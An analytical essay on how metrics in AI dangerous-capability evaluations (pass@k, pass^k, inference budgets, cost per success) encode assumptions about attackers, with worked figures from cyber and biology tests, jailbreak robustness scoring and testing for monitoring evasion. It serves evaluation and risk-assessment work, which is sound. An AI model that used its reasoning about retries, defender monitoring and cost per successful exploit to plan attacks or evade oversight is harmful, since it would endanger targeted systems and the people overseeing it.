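# How the choice of metric in dangerous capability evaluations implies a threat model

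## What these evaluations measure and what a threat model says

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Some are sets of exam questions. In others, a model spends a day or more trying to break into a real web browser, or volunteers carry out laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. The result is usually a number, which developers use along with other evidence to decide whether to release a model and with what protections.

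An evaluation's score depends on its metric, the rule that turns raw results into a score. An average over single attempts is informative about an attacker who gets one chance, while a score that credits the best of many attempts is informative about an attacker who can keep trying. In security, a threat model describes who causes a harm, with which resources, against which target and by which steps. Each metric therefore fits some threat models and not others, even if nobody wrote one down.

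### From a test to a decision

Developers test their own models and bring in outsiders for part of the work. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, these included SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security laboratory that tests models' hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model.

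A developer decides how to act on a score using its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. That was enough for the company to pause internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, though it had not yet shown that the capability was there. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had settled the question, and Astra became the first model the company placed at Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, the leadership judged them sufficient, and OpenAI released the model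 on 3 September with limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the main ways developers judge risk from evaluation results. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe an attacker must have to cause serious harm. A threat simulation has people or models carry out a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack.

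### Task, metric and threshold

One of Astra's biology tests shows the difference between a task, a metric and a threshold, which are easy to confuse. The task is a set of 322 questions from SecureBio about what went wrong in a virology experiment. The metric is the share of questions for which the model selects every true statement and no false ones. The threshold is 31%, OpenAI's estimate of what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI calls the threshold "indicative" because crossing it is only evidence about whether the model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is the level that matters in the framework.

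The metric alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Another test in the same card has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra refused to answer many of them. Its score is 63.33% (38 of 60) if refusals count as wrong answers and 90.00% (54 of 60) if they count as correct ones. OpenAI reports both and relies on the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. The lower figure fits a user who cannot get past the refusals, while the higher one fits an attacker who can get past all of them and receives a correct answer each time.

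### The parts of a threat model

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a threat model from an actor, a method of attack and a target. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides the actor into six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The following parts matter most for interpreting a score.

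| Part | What it states | Choices in an evaluation that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A lone person, a group, a state, or the model itself | Whether the test measures the model alone or a person using it |
| Skill | What the actor can already do | The baseline for comparison; how much expertise evaluators put into prompts and tools |
| Money and time | What the actor can spend | The limit on computing, hours or dollars per attempt |
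| Number of tries | How often the actor can fail and start again | Whether the score counts single attempts or any success in k attempts (pass@k) |
| Target and defences | What the actor attacks, and what protects it | The test environment; what counts as success |
| Steps to harm | The sequence from first action to damage | Which tasks the test contains; credit for whole tasks or for parts |
| Size of harm | Deaths, financial loss, systems out of service | Where the threshold sits |

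These parts vary independently. Zhang sketches a radicalised graduate researcher with real expertise in microbiology, several months and less than $1,000, and a criminal group of five with little knowledge of its target, between $50,000 and $1 million, and at most a week. A test with a small budget and months to work resembles the researcher's situation, while one with a large budget and a short deadline resembles the group's. Describing both as a "moderately capable actor" would not help an evaluator design a test for either.

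How much a model can add also depends on what the actor already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, access and staff, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. It can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply centrifuges. The same model may therefore leave a novice far below the gate but get a well-equipped laboratory through it. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, so the size of the harm has to be stated separately. CSIS wants evaluations to report which bottleneck the model removes for which actor, and which physical and human obstacles remain.

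*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from the decision to the test. An official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the worry is about insiders, developers who work at the targeted plant. The test can then leave out scouting the target from outside, because insiders already know the place, and ordinary programming, because developers can already do it. That leaves lateral movement, the ability to get from one computer on a network to more important ones. Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that moves through the network and does damage 10% of the time. An official worried about foreign hackers would need a different test. Even for insiders, a 10% success rate is grave if they can fail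 repeatedly without anyone noticing, but less so if they lose their access at the first alarm.

### The argument

The claim that a metric implies a threat model, and that this matters, rests on three premises:

1. A score bears on risk only through assumptions about how harm would come about.
2. The metric fixes some of those assumptions.
3. Reports often leave them unstated.

If all of these claims hold, a reader can draw a conclusion about an attacker nobody described, but there is a serious objection to each claim.

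### Whether a score needs assumptions at all

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why a model's failure on a test proves little by itself. Evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful act. Failing the proxy shows that the model cannot do the harmful act only if the act requires being able to do the proxy. If an attacker has another route, the failure is irrelevant. The conclusion also holds only if evaluators have thought of the relevant routes and drawn out the model's real ability. Partial success is just as hard to interpret. Gekker and colleagues observe that whether a model that solves 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model.

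In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes running into this problem while building evaluations with a team at Anthropic. A test of whether a model can mislead people is trivial for the model to pass if the people are careless and nearly impossible if they are experts, and nobody knew how much expertise a real attack would have to overcome. After months of trying to combine scores for separate skills into thresholds, the team felt unable to defend the results. It then started from assumptions about harm instead, simulating a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions and working backwards to the thresholds.

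A sceptic can reply that a cautious evaluator need not choose an attacker, because if a model fails even with many attempts, a large budget and expert help, every weaker attacker will fail too. Goemans and colleagues similarly recommend testing at least the "easiest" threat models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model that cannot enable these is unlikely to be a concern under other threat models.

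This is a good reason to prefer generous metrics when the aim is to show that a capability is absent. But it assumes that attackers can be ranked from weakest to strongest, and Zhang's researcher and criminal group cannot be. The test has to be generous in every respect, which evaluators cannot always manage. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have private collections of software vulnerabilities for training a model, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra might do. A larger problem is that when a model passes a generous test, the result shows that somebody with ample resources might succeed, but not whether a novice could, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards. Too strict a test can also lead to needless restrictions and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, to a loss of trust when a real danger appears.

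A relative assessment treats a new model as safe if it scores below an old one that did no harm. This still depends on a threat model, because somebody had to judge the old model safe, and the comparison relies on the assumptions behind that judgement. The comparison is also unreliable when the new model has an ability that the benchmarks do not cover. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new input or output format that helps with laboratory work, which could warrant thorough testing even in a model with unremarkable general scores.

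### Metrics chosen for other reasons

One objection to the second premise is that evaluators choose metrics because they are cheap or allow comparison with other models, without thinking about attackers. In many cases this is true. For example, OpenAI adjusted its scoring of ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests for Astra, to align better with the benchmark's public leaderboard. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets five attempts at each one, and the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, up to full control of the program. If any attempt reaches full control, the model scores 100% on that vulnerability. Otherwise, its score is the number of different signs seen across all five attempts, divided by 16.

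Suppose one attempt shows six signs, another shows four different ones, and the other three show none. The published rule gives 10/16, or 62.5%, while the average per attempt is 2/16, or 12.5%. The higher number fits an attacker who can try five times and combine the partial results, and the lower one fits an attacker with a single try. This is true whatever OpenAI's reason for choosing the rule.

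A metric implies a threat model only in the sense that the reported number is roughly the relevant one for some attackers and targets and misleading for others. This holds whatever its authors intended. They may have wanted only to rank models fairly, which is a good defence against a charge of carelessness but does not help a reader who wants to know about risk. *Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability, makes a similar point about measurement in general. It argues that evaluators should justify their choice of what a higher score means, because they have wide freedom in making it and because an average and an estimate of mastered skills are not directly comparable.

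Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios and succeeded at least once in nine of them. The average is more relevant to an operator who expects to catch an intruder at the first mistake, while the nine out of ten is more relevant if attackers can keep trying. The second figure is hard to use, though, because Irregular does not give the number of runs per scenario, and succeeding at least once is easier in fifty runs than in three.

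Whether an evaluation scores whole tasks or individual steps also affects which threat it fits. Gekker and colleagues note that giving credit only for a complete solution suits the threat of a model acting alone, while giving credit for individual steps suits the threat of a human attacker who needs help with some of them.

### What developers publish about attackers

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Four of the developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) describe no attacker for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Several others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, which develops coding models, gives the most concrete description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. An evaluator could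 work out from this roughly how many attempts to allow and at what cost. Zhang asks whether pass@100 or pass@5 better matches the time and money an actor can sustain, which an evaluator can't determine from a label like "well-resourced".

Developers do publish threat models, sometimes in detail. OpenAI's system card discusses lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents, and lists catastrophic cyber scenarios, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. OpenAI reasonably withholds its detailed biological scenarios because an attacker might learn from them, but shares them with selected outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to map the most likely combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks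 and harms. The same assessment scores that developer only 25% on how precisely it defines its method, because the framework does not explain how the developer will make the case or identify the bottlenecks.

The premise holds in a narrower form, which is that OpenAI names attackers but does not explain how they lead to its scoring rules. In biology, OpenAI does connect the attacker to the tests. It assumes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory knowledge, and it chooses four tests of that knowledge. In cybersecurity, the threat models are in the card's section on safeguards, apart from the benchmark results, and OpenAI's description of ExploitBench does not specify which attacker five attempts represent. It is uncertain how common this gap is, because Zhang surveyed frameworks and not system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting form on which evaluators would state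 the scenarios, actors and assumptions in scope, alongside the limits of the result.

### A safety case: the link written out

A more demanding remedy is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI institute, wrote a template for one kind, the inability argument that a model is safe to deploy because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards.

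Their argument runs downwards from a broad claim to evidence:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It therefore must not enable any of the threat models that matter. In the worked case, it must not raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. Two sets of hacking puzzles stand in for finding and exploiting flaws, each with a maximum score that the model must not exceed.
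4. Evaluators choose a set-up, for instance an automated test with a human supervising.
5. The model scores below the maximum.

Each step down needs a side-claim to justify it, for example that the puzzles predict performance on real infrastructure, or that the maximum score marks a real difference in how useful the model is to this attacker. The template also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail. One is that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to pick tasks on which the model does badly. How much effort evaluators should put into prompting and tools also depends on the attacker. They have done too little if they fall short of what the actor in the threat model could foreseeably achieve.

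Putting a metric into this structure shows what the metric assumes. Suppose a set has 40 puzzles, and trials with people put the apprentice level at 15. The model solves 12 when it gets one attempt at each, and 18 when any success in ten attempts counts. The safety claim holds under the first rule but not the second. Goemans and colleagues define the technical non-expert as someone with up to $1,000 and several weeks. Such a person can usually try more than once, so an evaluator who reports 12 should explain why only one attempt counts, perhaps because the operators of the target would notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

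The template has weaknesses, some of which are acknowledged in the paper. It treats claims as simply true or false, and it assumes several of them without support, including that evaluators have identified every important way they could underestimate a model. Its four lowest attacker tiers all have the same $1,000 budget, so a test that varied only spending could not distinguish them. An inability argument also cannot be used once the model has the ability. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards for cybersecurity, but for biology it still argues from inability at the Critical level, where none of its four current tests produced a result above the threshold.

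The template has no separate entry for the number of attempts. The definition of a realistic test setting mentions computing budget and internet access, but an evaluator would have to add attempts. Gekker and colleagues leave the number of runs out of the design of individual evaluations and assign it to the wider risk assessment. In either case, the person who sets the number may never have looked at the threat model.

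## How many attempts: pass@1, pass@k and success every time

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run the model several times on each task and combine the successes and failures into one number.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which evaluators estimate as the share of runs that succeeded. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, the strictest of the three, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the three measures equal p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. When p is 50%, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

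Researchers sometimes calculate these metrics differently. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), pass@1 is the number of challenges an agent solves in one run through a set of 104. Averaging several runs would give a steadier estimate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

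### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. The obvious way to measure it is to have a model write k programs for each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them works, but the result can vary a lot from one batch to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced what is now the standard estimator. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, 164 Python problems. For each problem they generated n = 200 programs, counted the c programs that passed a set of automatic checks, and calculated:

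pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups that contain only successes.

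According to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI calculated pass@12 in 2025 from 16 runs per task for its o3 and o4-mini models. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, pass@1 is 1/16, or 6.25%, but pass@12 is 75%. This is because choosing 12 runs leaves out four, and the successful run is among those four a quarter of the time.

Putting 6.25% into the simple formula gives a much lower answer, 1 − (15/16)^12 = 54%. This is the chance of picking the one successful run at least once in 12 picks, putting each run back before the next pick. The success is easier to miss this way because the same failure can be picked repeatedly. Chen and colleagues show that the simple formula underestimates pass@k on average, and that some of the gap remains even when the number of runs is more than five times k.

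The 75% estimate may still be wrong for this task. If the true success rate were exactly 1/16, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would be 54%. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times, 36% of the batches would contain no successes and give an estimate of 0%, 38% would contain one success and give 75%, and the rest would give 95% or more. These estimates average to the correct 54%, whereas those from the simple formula would average 43%. The standard estimator is therefore trustworthy across hundreds of tasks, but for one attack scenario a single run can move it from 0% to 75%.

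The jump is largest when k equals the number of runs. As *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, the estimate then shows only whether the model ever succeeded, so one success in 16 runs gives a pass@16 of 100%.

### What no success leaves open

If all 16 runs fail, the pass@k estimate is 0% for every k, but the model may still be able to do the task. A model with a true success rate of 17% would fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above 17%. At that rate, an attacker with 12 attempts and no penalty for failing would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 12 attempts give at most a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 340 failures in a row.

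### Free retries and a way to recognise success

Pass@k fits an attacker who can fail without consequences, faces an unchanged target each time and can tell when an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues describe the second condition by dividing targets into stateful and non-stateful. An attacker can reset a non-stateful target or find identical copies of it, so every attempt starts from the same position. A stateful target is changed by earlier attempts. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block an address that sent it a suspicious database command. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for stateful targets.

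The same attack can be stateful or non-stateful, depending on the defences. Wei and colleagues give malware that guesses passwords for network services as an example of a non-stateful attack. If a service locked the attacker out after five wrong guesses, the same attack would be stateful. An evaluator therefore can't choose k from a description of the attack alone.

Extra attempts helped Codex much more when automatic checks could identify a successful one. A version with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the checks picked out a working one, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest probability, it solved 44.5%, so the extra 99 attempts added about 7 percentage points instead of 40.

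Wei and colleagues argue that attackers usually have such a check, because they can see whether they have opened a protected file or decrypted a message. I find this convincing for breaking in but less so for staying hidden.

 

OpenAI reports that Astra's average success rate in Irregular's tests was 100% for both finding vulnerabilities and attacking simulated networks, but 52% for evasion. An intruder may not know that evasion has failed, because defenders who notice the intrusion can keep watching without reacting. Anyone who scores evasion with pass@k is therefore assuming that the intruder can tell when an attempt has failed.

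Pass@k can also be too low, even for an attacker who meets all the conditions. The estimator treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from failure. Wei and colleagues found that an agent that revised its instructions after each failed attempt did better than one that just repeated the task. Pass@k can also be too low because of the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. In one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each attempt a little worse but the set more varied. If evaluators tune a model for single attempts and calculate pass@100 from the same runs, they understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

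### When a failure is costly

Pass@1 fits an attacker who gets one try. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a skilled group, often working for a state, attacking a particular live system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, cause political trouble or permanently close that route. The group therefore needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, even if it has the budget for many more.

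Many targets fall between the two extremes, because defenders notice some failures and miss others. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + d(1 − p)). With p at 20%, this is 20% if every failure ends the campaign, 33% if half do and 71% if one in ten does. How well defenders monitor can therefore matter as much as the model's skill, and choosing between pass@1 and pass@k means guessing how good that monitoring is.

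Pass^k fits an operation in which every attempt must succeed. If an attacker must disable 12 electricity substations at once, and each attempt independently has a 95% chance of success, the plan has only a 54% chance of working. An attacker with a single target needs a high pass@1 instead.

The measure is also useful for testing whether a model behaves safely. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents ordinary requests that they could fulfil by crossing a safety boundary, and counts a task as passed only if all five attempts are free of violations, on the grounds that even one violation can be very damaging. OpenAI scores some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) the same way. If the attacker has a budget of n attacks, Astra has to withstand all n. The probability that it does is 100% minus the attacker's pass@n. A model that withstands 99% of independent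 attacks would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

### Some harder cases

Pass@k seems to fit best when the attacker has the target program on their own computer, since nobody else sees the failures. Yet Anthropic reports one such test as the share of single trials that succeed. The model has to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with the browser's outer protections removed. The test covers 50 categories of crash, with five trials for each. According to *Firefox 147*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved full control in 0.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 72.4%. The rate for Opus 4.6 is low, but it amounts to two successes in 250 trials, and an attacker who can run that many trials may need only one success. The finished attack still has to work on the victim's computer,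 perhaps at the first try, so pass@k fits the development of the attack better than its delivery.

Even when a login page locks after failed attempts, pass@1 may understate the risk, because an attacker who finds out which software the page runs may be able to install a copy and practise on it. Wei and colleagues describe this kind of preparation, in which attackers gather information about a target and imitate its behaviour offline. The attacker then uses the real page only for the last attempt. If the copy is accurate, that attempt's chance of success is close to the pass@k from practice, but if the copy lacks an important defence, the practice may help little.

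Laboratory work is different because success can take weeks to recognise. If a procedure takes six weeks to show a result, somebody with three months gets two tries. Getting 12 versions of the procedure from a model doesn't help much when nobody can tell which one is right, so pass@12 would exaggerate the danger. Pass@1 on a single question also fits poorly, because the person can describe what went wrong and ask again. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps, and it relies partly on bans to interrupt this, so too many suspicious questions can end the attacker's access to the model. A test built around a long troubleshooting conversation would be closer to this threat than any of the three scores for isolated questions.

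When an attacker sends one attack to thousands of targets, pass@k stops being informative. At a 1% success rate and 10,000 targets, at least one success is practically certain, but the expected number of victims is 100. That number is pass@1 multiplied by the number of targets, so pass@1 suits both a cautious attacker with one chance and a careless one who attacks everybody. According to Irregular, attackers who target everybody accept a low success rate and rely on scale, which makes the cost of each success important. However, the victims may not be a random 1%. If only badly configured systems are vulnerable, repeating the attack on the others achieves nothing. If a security company spots the attack early and blocks it for all its customers, thousands of separate targets start to behave like a single stateful one.

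### What an average over tasks hides

A benchmark's pass@1 is an average over tasks, so very different models can have the same average. Model A in the table always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four. Model B has a 60% chance on every task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Model B is more useful to an attacker who has one fixed target and can retry without penalty. Model A is more useful to an attacker who can choose among targets but can't risk a failure. Putting a benchmark's average into 1 − (1 − p)^k can overstate pass@k. For model A, it gives a pass@5 of 99%, when the true value is 60%.

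Real results mix both patterns. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of defensive security tasks, gives each agent four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 of 79.2%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@4 would have been about 99%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. The two scores also imply that it solved between 31% and 63% of the tasks on all four attempts. That range is too wide to show how dependable the model is, which is a good reason to report how many tasks were solved every time, sometimes and never, as *CWE-bench* does.

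The gain from retries also differs between models. SRE-Bench, one of OpenAI's tests for Astra, has 262 compiled programs that a model must analyse without the source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a pass@1 of 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts, the scores rose to 99.2% and 68.7%. Retries removed nearly all of Astra's failures, leaving two programs unsolved, but less than a third of Sol's, leaving 82. By this measure, an attacker who can retry gains more from the newer model than the difference in pass@1 suggests.

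### Which k developers and institutes use

Published tests in 2024 and 2025 used different values of k. Wei and colleagues list 10 for the British and American AI safety institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1, 30 for Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 12 for OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. For a task with a 5% success rate per attempt, these values would give pass@k scores of 40%, 79% and 46%. A reader who compared the scores directly could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in ability.

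The 2026 reports show no agreement on k either, though single-attempt scores are prominent in them.

| Report | Test | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench | Pass@1, from 10 trials per challenge |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox 147 | Share of 250 trials |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | Combined result of five attempts |
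| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated company networks | Number of successes in 10 attempts |

OpenAI does not explain why it chose four attempts for SRE-Bench. Someone with a program on their own computer could just as easily make forty attempts, though they might not have a grader to check which analysis was correct. For ExploitBench, OpenAI follows the benchmark's scoring method.

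Pass@1 is probably prominent partly because models have become too good for some of the older tests. Anthropic uses 35 of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which come from four competitions. The summary's page on *Cybench* reports a pass@1 of 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a higher k can't raise their scores, though it still can on harder tests.

Sources can disagree about which metric a published score uses. The Cybench summary lists Opus 4.6's 100% as pass@1 from 30 trials per challenge, whereas AI World describes it as pass@30. The summary is probably right, since it cites the chart in Anthropic's card, and the confusion may come from the number of trials. A pass@1 of 100% means that every trial succeeded, but a model could reach a pass@30 of 100% by solving each challenge once in 30 trials, which would give it a pass@1 of only 3.3%.

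Publishing the raw counts avoids this problem. One of the UK institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and AISI later reported six of ten for a newer version. From six successes in ten, a reader can work out a pass@1 of 60%, a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17%, and use whichever fits the attacker. AISI acknowledges that the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it resembles a target that an attacker can retry without consequence. Against a company whose security team responds to alarms, even the 60% is probably too high.

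## How much computing each attempt may use, and what a success costs

A model's success rate also depends on when the evaluator cuts off each attempt. Evaluators set this limit, called the inference budget, in tokens, turns, time or money. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. In a turn, the model takes one action, such as running a command, and sees the result. An attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the model was one command away from success.

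Setting a limit means guessing how much money and time the attacker has. A time limit fits an attacker who must strike before the target installs a security update, and a dollar limit fits one who pays for access to a commercial model. A turn limit is harder to match to any attacker, because the number of tokens per turn varies so much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts the turn limits of one software benchmark into tokens. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens.

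Readers often cannot tell which limit applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study, including system cards and leaderboards. They found no stated token limit in 69% and no stated cost limit in 93%.

### Dividing the bill by the successes

Irregular proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already used this measure for tasks such as mathematics problems. Irregular calculates it for a leading model on two of Irregular's own hacking challenges.

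| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

In the first case, a success takes about 59 runs on average, which costs about $224 at $3.81 per run. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a task as practically solved, because many attackers can afford a few hundred dollars. Someone who saw only the 1.7% success rate might conclude that the model can't do the task.

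An attacker with exactly $224 can pay for 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. More than a third of such attackers would therefore run out of money before succeeding. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or $670. The average cost per success is a better guide for somebody who attacks many times, because good and bad luck even out.

The successful runs alone cost much less, but nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also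 produced several dozen other findings. The price of a success therefore depends on which findings an attacker can use. An attacker who needs a flaw as serious as that one should expect to pay something like the full $20,000. If there were 40 findings and an attacker could use any of them, the price would be about $500.

Cost per success is unreliable when the counts are small. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but 4.16% is about one success in 24. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between about $190 and $38,000.

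When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero, and Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite, though no finite test can establish that. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The amount spent also gives a rough lower limit on the average cost of a success. A long series of n failures rules out, at 95% confidence, success rates above about 3/n, so if the runs cost similar amounts, the limit is about a third of the total spent. For $10,000 that is about $3,300, which the criminal group that Zhang sketches could easily afford.

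### Attackers whose main obstacle is money

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers with limited resources who target many systems, can try again after a failure and rarely face consequences. Defenders have to pick out real attacks from harmless traffic, and monitoring all of it can cost more than attacking. The measure is a poor guide to an attack on a single, closely watched system, because the attacker may get only one or two attempts, even though $965 would pay for about 24 at the second challenge.

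Prices also go out of date quickly. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Irregular suggests also publishing token counts so that readers can apply current prices.

This deals with cheaper tokens but not with better models, which may need fewer tokens. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and devices, its successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. The expected cost per success probably fell even more, because Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol only 34.

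The figures also come from tests that usually have no active defenders, and the evaluator has already paid for the tools around the model. An attacker who can't build such tools will pay more for each success, while an expert with better ones may pay less. Irregular recommends leaving a margin for these differences, so it is safer to read $224 as "hundreds of dollars" than as an exact price.

### What longer runs uncover

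Evaluators used to have a good reason to keep limits low, because extra tokens rarely changed the result. Models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, reports that this had begun to change by November 2025. Both organisations ran some of their private hacking tests on older and newer models with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability.

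These long runs were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. The technical non-expert in the safety case template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred runs at AISI's average price. Low computing limits therefore often reflect the evaluator's costs more than the attacker's. Testing ten models on 71 tasks, with five runs each, would cost about $35,000 at $10 a run, whereas an attacker pays only for runs on the task they need to complete.

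AISI found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token limit doubled, so longer runs use many tokens for each extra success. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower limit and at least 117 million at the higher one, where there are more than two failures for every success. The higher limit therefore makes an attempt six times as likely to succeed, while using about three times as many tokens per success.

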